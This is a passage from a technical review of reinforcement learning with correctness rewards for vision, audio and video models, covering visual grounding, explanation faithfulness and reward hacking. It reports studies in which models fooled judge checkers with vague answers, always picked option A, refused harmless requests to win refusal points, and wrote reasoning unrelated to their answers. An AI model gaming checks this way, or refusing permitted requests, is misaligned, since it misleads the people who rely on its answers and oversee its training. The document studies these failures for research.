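At 3B, real diagrams are clearly best, and blank images again produce half the gain. At 7B, the model trained on wrong diagrams comes out ahead by 0.7 points. That lead is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better, but the real ones brought no visible benefit. The pattern also appears outside geometry. After training on CLEVR, a set of questions about simple computer-drawn objects, the 7B model averaged 51.93% with real images and 52.37% with blank ones.

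These models also relied on images at test time. The accuracy of the 7B model trained on real diagrams fell from 53.52% to 30.68% when Zhang and colleagues tested it with blank ones. One of the four tests, MathVerse, presents its problems in several versions, some with the information mainly in the words and others with it mainly in the diagram. Training on real diagrams raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the wordiest version but only 1.7 points on the version that depends most on the diagram. Zhang and colleagues infer that rewarding right answers chiefly amplifies the reasoning ability of the underlying language model.

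Anything the model writes about a blank diagram is invented, and GRPO reinforces it whenever the answer is right. The 7B model's accuracy on blank-image Geometry3K problems rose from 9.7% to 14.1% during such training. Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the rewarded responses contain sound reasoning about the text, and that the model learns from this reasoning. That is a reasonable explanation for the better answers, but it leaves open whether false descriptions also became more common.

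### Better scores, worse eyesight

Benchmark accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse at finding things in a picture. To measure this, Ye and colleagues drew pairs of plots that differed in only one fact. The question asked for one coordinate of a labelled point, and the right answer was different for each plot. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero.

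The untrained 3B model solved 45.5% of 600 such pairs. After a hundred training steps on real geometry diagrams, its accuracy was nearly unchanged, at about 47%. The model did improve on an easier task, reading the value of a point that an arrow already marked. Its accuracy on those pairs rose by 14 percentage points, whether it had trained on real diagrams or gray canvases.

Ye and colleagues then trained two models for 400 steps on real diagrams. Their accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the share of plot pairs they solved fell to 40.7% and 41.3%. Unlike the shorter runs, these longer ones let the vision encoder change, included problems that the researchers had previously filtered out, and gave credit for format. The experiment therefore shows that grounding can decline under this reward, but not which difference causes the decline. Grounding does not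 always decline, since a 7B model trained for 100 steps on real diagrams improved slightly on the plots, by 3.5 points.

Three 3B models trained on gray canvases each failed about 50 pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. All three were wrong on 40 questions, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer. At least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake on 29 of those 39. The real diagrams can't have taught the models these errors, since three of the models were trained without them. Training seems to have strengthened tendencies that the untrained model already had.

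### The lowest point on the plot

The same reward has very different effects when a model can earn it only by looking at the image. Ye and colleagues designed their training questions about plots of labelled points to require this. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate in a plot of eight points. The model has to identify K8 as the lowest point, find it at (−1, −1), and answer −1. In a second plot, K8 is at (6, −1) and everything else is unchanged. The question is the same and K8 is still the lowest point, but the right answer is now 6.

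If a model ignores the picture and answers −1 with probability a and 6 with probability b, its average accuracy over the two plots is (a + b)/2. This can't exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only if the model never answers anything but −1 or 6. In practice, the untrained 7B model did far worse without the pictures, getting 133 of 46,080 attempts right, or 0.3%.

The example also shows that a description can be true without explaining the answer. "K8 is the lowest point" is true of both plots, so a model could write it each time and still answer −1 twice. An explanation has to include K8's horizontal position, which is what changed between the plots.

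Some of the other pairs change which point is lowest, and some change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. From 720 such scenes, Ye and colleagues made 2,880 questions, half asking for a coordinate and half for the point's label. They trained the 7B model with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a right answer and half for the required format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points each. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100.

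Three control experiments show where the gain came from:

- When the researchers replaced the test plots with gray canvases, the trained model's accuracy fell to zero, so it wasn't guessing.
- When they trained on gray canvases and tested on real plots, the model gained essentially nothing. Over four repetitions with different random seeds, training on real plots led by an average of 35 points after 30 steps.
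- When they kept the real plots in training but added a caption from which the model could read the answer, it earned nearly full reward and learned much less. Its accuracy on plots without captions rose by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points for models that trained without captions.

The caption experiment is the most informative because the images, questions and reward stayed the same. An easier route to the answer was enough to remove nearly two thirds of the gain. This is directly relevant to training sets in which the question's wording or the answer options give away the answer.

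This remedy needs a program that draws pictures and works out the answers, but no outside model, human labels or written explanations. Training only on plots for 30 steps, however, lowered a model's score on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture with one third plots gave a score of 51.9% on ordinary questions and kept more than 80% of the gain on plots.

However, the experiment tested only the model's answers. During these tests the model could write at most 32 tokens, and the format reward required only a marked answer, with no reasoning. Ye and colleagues have shown how to make the third premise true for one kind of picture. It remains to be tested whether a model trained this way also describes the picture accurately when it can write a longer response.

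### Visual findings that make no difference

An ungrounded explanation could do the most harm when the question is medical. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had released: the model without further training, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained the same way on medical questions with images. The 400 test questions came from four collections of pathology slides, radiology scans and other medical images. Each model answered every question three times: with the right image, with a gray image, and with another image from the same collection.

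| Model | Accuracy | Answers that changed with the wrong image | Responses that described a visual finding | Share of those where the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 48.2% | 68% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 50.0% | 74% | 53.4% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% | 70% | 60.9% |

The most accurate model was the least sensitive to its image. Its accuracy lead is only nine questions out of 400, so it may be due to chance. The difference in sensitivity is about 34 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

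The image-trained model had learned from questions in PMC-VQA, and its results there suggest that training improved its ability to answer without the relevant image far more than its ability to answer with it. Its accuracy was 7 points higher than the untrained model's with the right image (57% against 50%), but 19 points higher with either a gray image (48% against 29%) or the wrong image (44% against 25%).

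Zafar and colleagues use the term "hallucinated visual reasoning" for responses that describe a visual finding but give the same answer with the wrong image. The term is too strong, because the finding may be true and the right answer may be the same for both images, as it would be for two healthy livers. Some of the unchanged answers are therefore correct responses to similar scans. The K8 plots don't have this problem, because the researchers know that the answer should change.

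One of the printed responses contains an invented finding. The question is whether the liver is normal, and the wrong image is a chest X-ray. The text-trained model writes that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but then reports that the liver appears normal in size and shape. The image-trained model is more careful here and gives no judgment, although it ignored its images more often overall.

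The text-trained model exists because of a surprising earlier result. According to Zafar and colleagues, the team that released the models had found that text-only medical training improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on medical image questions by about 1.4%, while training with images improved them by about 0.2%. The team suspected this was because its text questions were better written. Whatever the reason, a higher score on medical image questions is weak evidence that a model has learned to read the images.

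### Listening tasks with built-in answers

With speech, a model may be able to take another shortcut and answer from the words alone. In their survey, Guo and colleagues point out that a transcript leaves out some or all of the tone, emotion, overlapping voices and background events. They list shortcut learning among the main obstacles to audio reasoning.

Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-R1*, apply to sound much the same idea that Ye and colleagues applied to plots. They cut up about 24,000 ordinary recordings to make three kinds of multiple-choice question:

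- *Identity detection:* the model hears a five-second clip and two candidates, and has to say which of them come from the same recording. A matching candidate is an exact copy of the clip.
- *Region inpainting:* the middle of a recording is silent, and the model has to pick the missing piece from four candidates.
- *Temporal ordering:* the model hears three pieces of a recording out of order and has to put them back in order.

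Cutting up the recording determines the right answer, so training needs no human labels and no outside model. The reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.2 for the required format. A model that doesn't use the audio can still guess right a quarter of the time in region inpainting, but the wording of the question doesn't help it do better than chance.

Training Qwen2.5-Omni on all three tasks raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 97.6% on identity detection, from 75.0% to 96.4% on inpainting and from 27.3% to 59.7% on ordering. More usefully, its average on three established tests of audio understanding rose from 62.2% to 66.2%. Three other models also improved on all three tests, by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

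Unlike Ye and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues also evaluated the explanations. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the recording and the model's reasoning, and had it score from 1 to 5 how well the recording supported the claims about it. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than the untrained one, while a copy fine-tuned on only the answers to the same questions generally scored lower on reasoning quality. This suggests that rewarding only answers can improve what a model writes about its input when the questions require listening.

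The judge also saw the correct answer, which could have led it to score reasoning more generously when it reached that answer. The main comparisons also leave out a model trained on silent audio. Training on gray canvases produced half the gain in geometry, so some of the four-point improvement on the established tests could likewise have occurred without the sound.

### A description in place of the picture

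Another approach keeps ordinary image questions but adds a reward for the description. In Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, the model first describes the picture, then reasons, then answers. Training takes three steps for each response:

1. The model sees the picture and the question and writes the description, the reasoning and an answer. It earns the usual reward if the answer is right.
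2. The same model gets the question and its own description, without the picture, and answers again. It earns a second reward if this answer is right too.
3. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward, and training combines the two with equal weight.

The second reward builds a sufficiency test into training by having the model read its own explanations. It needs no outside model, no labels beyond the right answers and no pre-written explanations. This extra pass lengthened a short training run of a 7B model from about 10.5 hours to 13.

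In the K8 plot, a description that puts the lowest point at x = 6 instead of x = −1 would normally lose the second reward, but an error about some other point would not affect the reward. A description that only states the answer would pass. Like other sufficiency tests, this one also can't detect an invented finding that fits the right answer. It is also unclear whether the reward acts on the description. The stated aim is to improve the description, but the published formulas apply the second advantage to the text that the model writes in the second pass, which doesn't include the description.

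Li and colleagues compared their method with training that rewarded only the answers, using the same 47,000 questions. Their method raised average accuracy over seven tests from 47.1% to 48.8% for a 3B model and from 50.7% to 52.2% for a 7B model. A third model, MiMo-VL-7B, went from 46.0% to 49.5%.

The descriptions improved less than the answers did. Li and colleagues measured the "language shortcut rate", which is how often a model answered correctly after giving a description from which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not work out the answer. With the extra reward, their reported average falls from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. These averages don't match the rates they list for the seven tests, whose plain average falls from 9.1% to 8.4% at 3B and stays at 8.7% at 7B. On one test of real-world photographs, the 7B model's rate rose from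 10.8% to 13.4%. These figures are weak evidence that the reward makes descriptions more complete, and they don't measure whether the descriptions are true.

### Hiding the evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) tests reliance on the image directly, during training. Suppose the question is how many wheels a car has, and the model answers "4". The method hides the car and checks whether "4" becomes less likely. To hide a region, it replaces the vectors that represent that part of the image with the average of the neighbouring ones. The drop in support for an answer y is

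s(region) = log π(y | image, question) − log π(y | image with the region hidden, question)

Hiding any part of an image may disturb the model, so the method also hides several regions of the same size elsewhere and compares the drops:

m = tanh( (s(evidence region) − average s elsewhere) / (standard deviation of s elsewhere + ε) )

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The margin m lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when the answer depends on the evidence region more than on the others. The reward combines it with R, the score for a correct answer:

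reward = R · g(m) + 0.1 · m, where g(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(m / 0.2))

Suppose two answers are both right (R = 1), and hiding other regions lowers the log-probability by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the first answer, hiding the car lowers it by 1.2, so m is 0.96 and the reward is about 1.10. For the second, hiding the car lowers it by only 0.1, so m is −0.20 and the reward is about 0.10.

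The method needs a rough location for the evidence, which it gets from COCO, a public collection of photographs with boxes marking the objects in them. The boxes are weak labels because they show where an object is but not whether it matters to the question. They still carry information, since the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015 when the researchers used a random object's box instead.

In a matched comparison, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the same 15,314 examples with and without the evidence margin. Over nine tests, the model averaged 62.46% before training, 61.22% after training with a reward for correctness alone, and 73.80% after training with the margin. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the correctness-only model scored 36.00%, 30 points below the untrained model, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Without MMMU, the gap between the two trained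 models is still about 9 points. On three other models, the method improved the average by 1.3 to 5.9 points over the untrained versions, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of the margin from that of ordinary training.

The reward encourages the model to rely on the image, which has a side effect when the image is blank. Some questions in a science test come with a blank image, such as one asking for the mass of a cement truck. The untrained model picks the sensible option, but the trained model replies that it cannot tell from the image, which the test counts as wrong. This would be good behaviour in a radiology assistant, but the question required only common knowledge.

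The default version scores only the final answer, so it makes the answer depend on the right part of the picture but doesn't check the explanation. Another version applies the margin to the reasoning, averaged over its tokens. On counting questions, this shortened the reasoning to an average of 3.6 tokens, because the model could raise the average margin by dropping words that didn't depend on the object.

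### Grounding as a condition

A more direct way to get true explanations is to have another model check them against the picture. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about spatial relations. It first measures the effects of ordinary GRPO training with rewards for correctness and format. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. By the end, 72.7% of the visual claims in the reasoning were true. In one response, the model wrote that no paths were visible, then correctly answered that there was one.

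Their method maximises the usual reward subject to three conditions:

- At least 95% of right answers should follow from the reasoning, as judged by a language model that doesn't see the image.
- On average, at least 95% of the visual claims in each response with a right answer should be true, as judged by a vision-language model that does see it.
- The boxes that the model draws around objects should match the reference boxes with an average score of at least 0.7, on the questions that have reference boxes.

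The first two conditions cover only right answers. Otherwise the model could satisfy them with wrong answers that it explained accurately and coherently.

Each condition k has a weight λₖ, which starts at 1 and changes after every batch:

λₖ ← λₖ + 0.05 · (target − batch average), kept between 0 and 5

If 75% of the visual claims in a batch are true, that weight rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. A hundred such batches would double it. Once the model exceeds the target, the weight falls again. The advantage of a rollout is then

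A = A(task) + Σₖ λₖ · Aₖ

where GRPO scales each advantage separately within the group. Cao and colleagues also scaled their rewards separately, for much the same reason.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box scores added into one reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency condition only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
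| All three conditions, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| All three conditions, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

With all three conditions, the share of true visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. GPT-5.4 made these final judgments and was not the judge used in training, so the model hadn't simply learned to produce claims that its training judge would accept. Among these methods, this one most clearly made explanations more truthful. Separate scaling seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy and consistency, and the adjustable weights add about one point of accuracy.

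It also relies on outside help more than the other methods do. Training uses reference boxes for some of the questions and Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, Kancheti and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 45,000 explanations written by a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Because the model had these explanations to copy, the results don't show what the three conditions would achieve without them.

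The trained model does not always meet these conditions. On the test questions, 86% of its claims were true, short of the 95% target set for training. On MindCube, the hardest test, only 60.1% were true, up from 37.3%. The judge also checks whether each claim matches the picture, but not whether the answer depended on the claim. A model could still pick its answer from a superficial reading of the picture and then write a true and consistent account of the scene. That account would help a reader check the answer, but it could mislead someone trying to predict when the model will fail.

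## Reward hacking under a correctness reward

The fourth premise is that nothing easier to produce than a good explanation earns the reward. If something easier does, training can raise the reward without making the model better at the task, which is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys examples from multimodal models. Some models guess the answer from the wording of the question, some invent calculations that happen to give the right number, and some draw a box around the whole image to raise their score for locating an object.

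These problems have different causes. The table sorts them, using the shoulder scan question as an example, where the right answer is B. A perfect correctness reward here means one whose answer checker makes no mistakes.

| What earns the reward | Example | Would a perfect correctness reward permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty answer checker | The model answers "the correct option" and a judge model accepts it | No, because the model never chose B |
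| A shortcut to the right answer | The model picks B because B is often right | Yes |
| Extra points for format, length or keywords | The model answers C but earns points for mentioning cartilage | No, because the answer is wrong and mentioning cartilage earns nothing |

Better checkers and simpler rewards can remove much of what researchers call reward hacking, but they can't stop a model from earning the reward through a shortcut.

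### Wrong answers that pass the check

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, 2025) describes how models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI learned to fool a judge model that checked their answers. After more than 500 rounds of training in pilot experiments, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judge models gave such answers high rewards.

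A checker that follows fixed rules can also be too lenient. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A checker that tests only whether the output labels each example correctly will accept a list of labels with no rule. GPT-5 and other models trained with checkable rewards gave such lists, while GPT-4o and other models without that training did not.

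When a checker accepts wrong answers, the reward can rise while the model gets worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the share of responses that are truly correct as

correct = p(1 − q)

where p is the share that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Suppose p rises from 50% to 70% during training while q rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward goes up by 20 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. The record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so someone has to audit a sample of accepted responses by other means.

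Researchers disagree about whether training makes such errors more common or only preserves those the starting model already made. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that this depends on how many problems accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the other 63. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. That average comes from ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. "A correct number between 0 and 10" is the kind of error that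 training may not reduce, because it fits almost any counting question.

A weak checker can also hurt a model's performance in subjects it doesn't check. In one run, the GLM-V Team used a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics and weaker ones for two other groups of image questions. The model learned to exploit the weak checkers. After step 150, its rewards for science and mathematics stopped growing and its scores on benchmarks in those subjects fell sharply. The team blames the checker for questions with several images, but the one for single-image questions was also faulty, and this run doesn't separate their effects.

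The team's remedy was to write a different check for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Check |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compare numbers within a tolerance; for other answers, require an exact match or ask a judge model |
| Charts | Compare numbers within a tolerance, except for years; for text, try an exact match and then ask a judge model |
| Reading text in an image | 1 − (number of character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text) |
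| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap the reference boxes closely enough |
| Long documents | Ask a judge model whether the meaning matches |

If the right answer is 43 and the model writes "43.0", it earns full credit on a mathematics problem. When the task is to read the text in an image, the same answer earns 0.5 because two of its four characters are extra. The model must also put special markers around its final answer so that the checker doesn't have to find it in a long response. The team recommends testing every checker on the kinds of output it will receive.

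Further checks give a low reward to responses that mix a lot of Chinese and English or repeat large blocks of text. These are the only checks the team describes that apply to the reasoning as well as the answer. They make the reasoning easier to read but don't test whether it is true.

### Points for refusals, format and keywords

Every extra reward gives the model another way to earn points without doing the task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Each request came with an image, and the models had to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. The models first learned from written responses and then trained with GRPO on one of several rewards.

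The researchers compared the rewards against a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, called the *oracle*. The oracle labelled responses as hacking if, for example, they ignored the request, refused it needlessly or gave a stock refusal. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of responses with that label.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outcome-only" | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
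| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware, plus keywords from the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The name "outcome-only" is misleading, because this reward never checks whether an answer is right. A program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and gives points according to how risky the request is. Refusing a dangerous request earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 points, whatever the answer says, and refusing it costs 1.5. If a request is dangerous with probability r, the expected points are

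refuse: 3r − 1.5(1 − r)  answer: −3r + 1.5(1 − r)

Refusing is better whenever r is above one third. About 36% of the training requests were dangerous, so a model that refused everything without looking at the image would average +0.12 points, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word. If the model is choosing between a ten-word refusal and a hundred-word answer, this penalty lowers the threshold for refusing from 33% to 23%.

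For requests of unclear risk, refusing earns 2 points and answering earns only 0.5. When Yao and colleagues added such requests to the training and test sets, the 2B model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%. The rates of 42.6% and 48.1% therefore measure hacking under a reward that favours refusal, not under a correctness reward.

The answer-aware reward comes closer, because it compares the response with a reference answer and gives less weight to refusals. But it makes the comparison by counting shared words:

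keyword points = 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

If the reference answer is "The bone is not broken", the response "The bone is broken" contains four of its five words and earns 2.68 out of 3 points, even though it states the opposite. The hacking rates of 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest are therefore at best a rough guide to what a correctness reward would produce on this task.

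Larger models hacked less under every reward, but increasing model size didn't make up for a poor reward. With the outcome-only reward, the oracle rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses as worse than those from the same model before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, that share fell to 26.4%.

To find out whether training had created the failures, Yao and colleagues also computed a *newly rewarded failure rate*. This is the share of new responses that the oracle labelled as hacking, counting only requests where the training reward scored the new response above the one from before reinforcement learning. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacking, and the reward scores the new response higher in 50 cases, 25 of them hacking. The hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate for both the 2B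 and the 32B model, under both the "outcome-only" and the answer-aware reward. This shows that the rewards favoured hacking responses. It is weaker evidence that training created the failures, because the rate doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure.

The training algorithm also mattered. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to its scaling of rewards. If one rollout in eight produces the refusal sentence, its advantage under GRPO is 2.65, the same as if the reward were 1 instead of 5, while under standard RLOO it is 6. But GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high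 reward, so slower learning may explain some of its resistance.

In another test, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of answers to questions about charts. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1. A format reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to rise with it.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to reward visual evidence. For each training image, a model had listed about 19 visible objects, people and actions. A response earned points for mentioning them and lost points for words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer. Hacking rose by only 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 responses out of 320, but it rose at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can mention things without using them. For example, "I cannot assist. The image contains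 knives" would earn evidence points even though it is a stock refusal. The penalty also punishes true observations that the list leaves out.

On chart questions, the researchers replaced the keyword count with a judge model that checked the response's claims against the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This improvement is plausible because a judge with access to the image can reject a mere list of objects. However, the comparison with keywords changes the task as well as the checker. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, so training may have taught the model to produce what that particular judge accepts. All the hacking rates depend on an oracle from the same model family as the models it rated, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may reflect its biases.

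### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can still take shortcuts when the answer checker is perfect and the reward includes no extra points. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records applies here too, because it doesn't depend on what "correct" means. Suppose a response counts as correct only if the answer is right and the model reached it by doing the task. Then even a perfect answer checker accepts incorrect responses, and no one can tell from the record of rewards how many.

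Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built such a case with text-only models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the right option. Every rewarded answer in training was correct, but a model could earn the reward by always choosing A, without doing any arithmetic. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama-3.1-8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. A copy trained on shuffled options got 82% right.

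A model that can solve 82% of the problems gets an average reward of 0.82 per question by solving them, but it gets 1 by always choosing A. A model that can solve nearly all of them gains less from this shortcut, which may be why the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models kept writing good solutions that had no effect on their choice. In one response from a model trained this way, the reasoning explicitly rejects option A, and the model then picks A. A judge model found that the share of Qwen2.5-3B's responses that reasoned to the right answer but gave a wrong option rose from 6% to 66% after training on shuffled options. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, showed a rise from 0% to 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but it clearly rose. Someone who read only the reasoning would have correctly concluded that these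 models could do the task, but would not have known that their answers were often wrong.

The opening stage of training probably made the effect stronger. The models gave only a letter in that stage, so they could learn to choose A before they wrote any reasoning. The habit was also harder to undo than to learn. After 200 more training steps with the answer options shuffled, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A for about 84% of questions on other subjects.

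Real training sets are seldom this lopsided, but the experiment shows that the fourth premise depends on the questions as well as the checker. The GLM-V Team turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones to reduce lucky guesses, which also removes any pattern in the position of the right option. Clues in the wording remain, and a model can improve at geometry questions even when it trains on blank images.

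In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) looked for a shortcut that a model might learn when trained on video. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward that was 90% correctness and 10% format, and measured how often its answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. In both runs, the rate was 75–78% for about 16 steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. Xu concludes that the model had stopped using the video. That is possible, but shuffling leaves each frame intact, so a model that finds the answer in a single frame will also give the same answer after shuffling.

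Xu then subtracted a penalty of λ whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. The share of unchanged answers ended at 67% with λ = 1 and at 48% with λ = 2. A penalty of 1 lowered the share to 60% when it began before the jump, but left it between 78% and 88% when it began afterward.

Accuracy also fell, from 82% without the penalty to 61% and 55%. Xu interprets the drop as a sign that the shortcut had inflated the original score. The penalty itself could also have caused it. With λ = 1, a right answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled gets a total reward of 0, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. The model therefore gets more reward for answering wrongly on questions that don't depend on the order of the frames.

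Free-form answers are harder to guess, but models can still reach them by shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how leading models solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A judge found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers, depending on the model, came from guessing, trial and error or similar methods instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Companies train these models in many ways, so the study can't show that correctness rewards cause the behaviour.

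Some of these verdicts are debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tested numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer. The model also described its shortcut openly, whereas the models that always chose A sometimes wrote sound solutions and ignored them.

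A correctness reward can also weaken grounding that a model has already learned. Tan, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft Research report a small comparison in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 85,000 examples whose reasoning gave the coordinates of the objects it mentioned. They then trained one copy with a reward for right answers alone and another with Argos, which also scores the reasoning. With only the answer reward, the accuracy of the coordinates dropped rapidly on new kinds of questions, and the share of right answers fell too.

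Argos uses separate detection and segmentation models to check whether each point lands on the object that the text names. A larger model also rates how well the reasoning supports the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing for either. For a right answer, the reward is

(1 + G + 0.1 · Q) / 2.1

where G is the share of points that land on their objects and Q is the rating of the reasoning. A right answer with three of four points in place and a rating of 0.9 earns 0.88. A wrong answer with perfect points earns 0, which prevents the model from collecting points for accurate descriptions alone.

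The effect on answers was much smaller than on grounding. In another small-scale comparison, over eight tests of spatial reasoning, visual errors and planning, the full reward beat the answer-only reward by about one point on average. On one test, about left and right or up and down, the answer-only model scored slightly higher. Someone who looked only at benchmark scores could easily have missed the loss of grounding. Like Faithful GRPO, Argos doesn't check whether the answer depended on the objects the text describes.

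## Empty, collapsed and unreadable text

A correctness reward has little control over the text a model writes before its answer if the model can reach the right answer without that text. If the model does need the text, the reward makes it useful to the model but not necessarily readable. The text can degenerate in four ways, which have different causes, so a defence against one may not prevent another.

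| What the text becomes | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase | "Let's analyze the image" before every answer | Accuracy is about the same whatever the text, so nothing favours text about this particular image |
| A direct answer | The reasoning shrinks until little comes before the letter | Short text earns at least as much as long text |
| Repetition or mixed languages | A proof switches from English to Chinese halfway through | The reward doesn't depend on wording |
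| Useful but unreadable text | The right number follows working that no one can check | The text helps the model, and nothing in the reward depends on a human reader |

MedVLM-R1 and the instruction-tuned version of VisualThinker-R1-Zero have already supplied examples of stock phrases.

### Text that fits any question

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call the drift into stock phrases *template collapse*. They studied models that learn by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles, answer questions and use websites, and they argue that the usual warning sign misses the problem. Developers often watch entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. The overall variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

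H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Suppose a model has four stock paragraphs and picks one at random for every scan. H(Z | X) is then 2 bits, which seems like enough variety, but I(X; Z) is zero because the choice of paragraph doesn't depend on the scan.

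To estimate the mutual information, the researchers compute how likely the model would have been to write each text in response to each question in the batch. They then count how often the true question gives the highest probability. With 64 questions, pure boilerplate would match its own question about 1.6% of the time. The test needs no second model, but it doesn't check whether the text is true, and a text could pass by repeating the question.

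Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to questions on which all the rollouts earn nearly the same reward, so that correctness hardly affects the update. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) still affect it, but neither favours text about the question. When they sorted questions by how much the rewards varied, the task reward's effect on the update grew with the variation, while the effect of the other two terms stayed the same. This explanation is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty, since the reference model presumably wrote about its input. It also can't explain collapse in runs that use neither term.

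The researchers tested the idea on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A model trained on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards solved 21.1% of the puzzles, while one trained on the quarter with the least varied rewards solved 11.0%. The first model's text also depended more on its input. Dropping prompts whose rewards varied little during ordinary training raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the measure of input dependence from 0.83 to 1.80. But when the researchers kept every prompt and used only the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards, success rose to 16.8% while input dependence fell to 0.20, so a model can evidently get better at a task while its reasoning becomes more generic.

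Reasoning also became shorter in all eight settings the paper plots, several of them visual. The paper treats this as a sign of template collapse, but one of the eight was a Sokoban run that used the paper's remedy, so shorter reasoning can't be a reliable sign on its own.

### Paying a model to think

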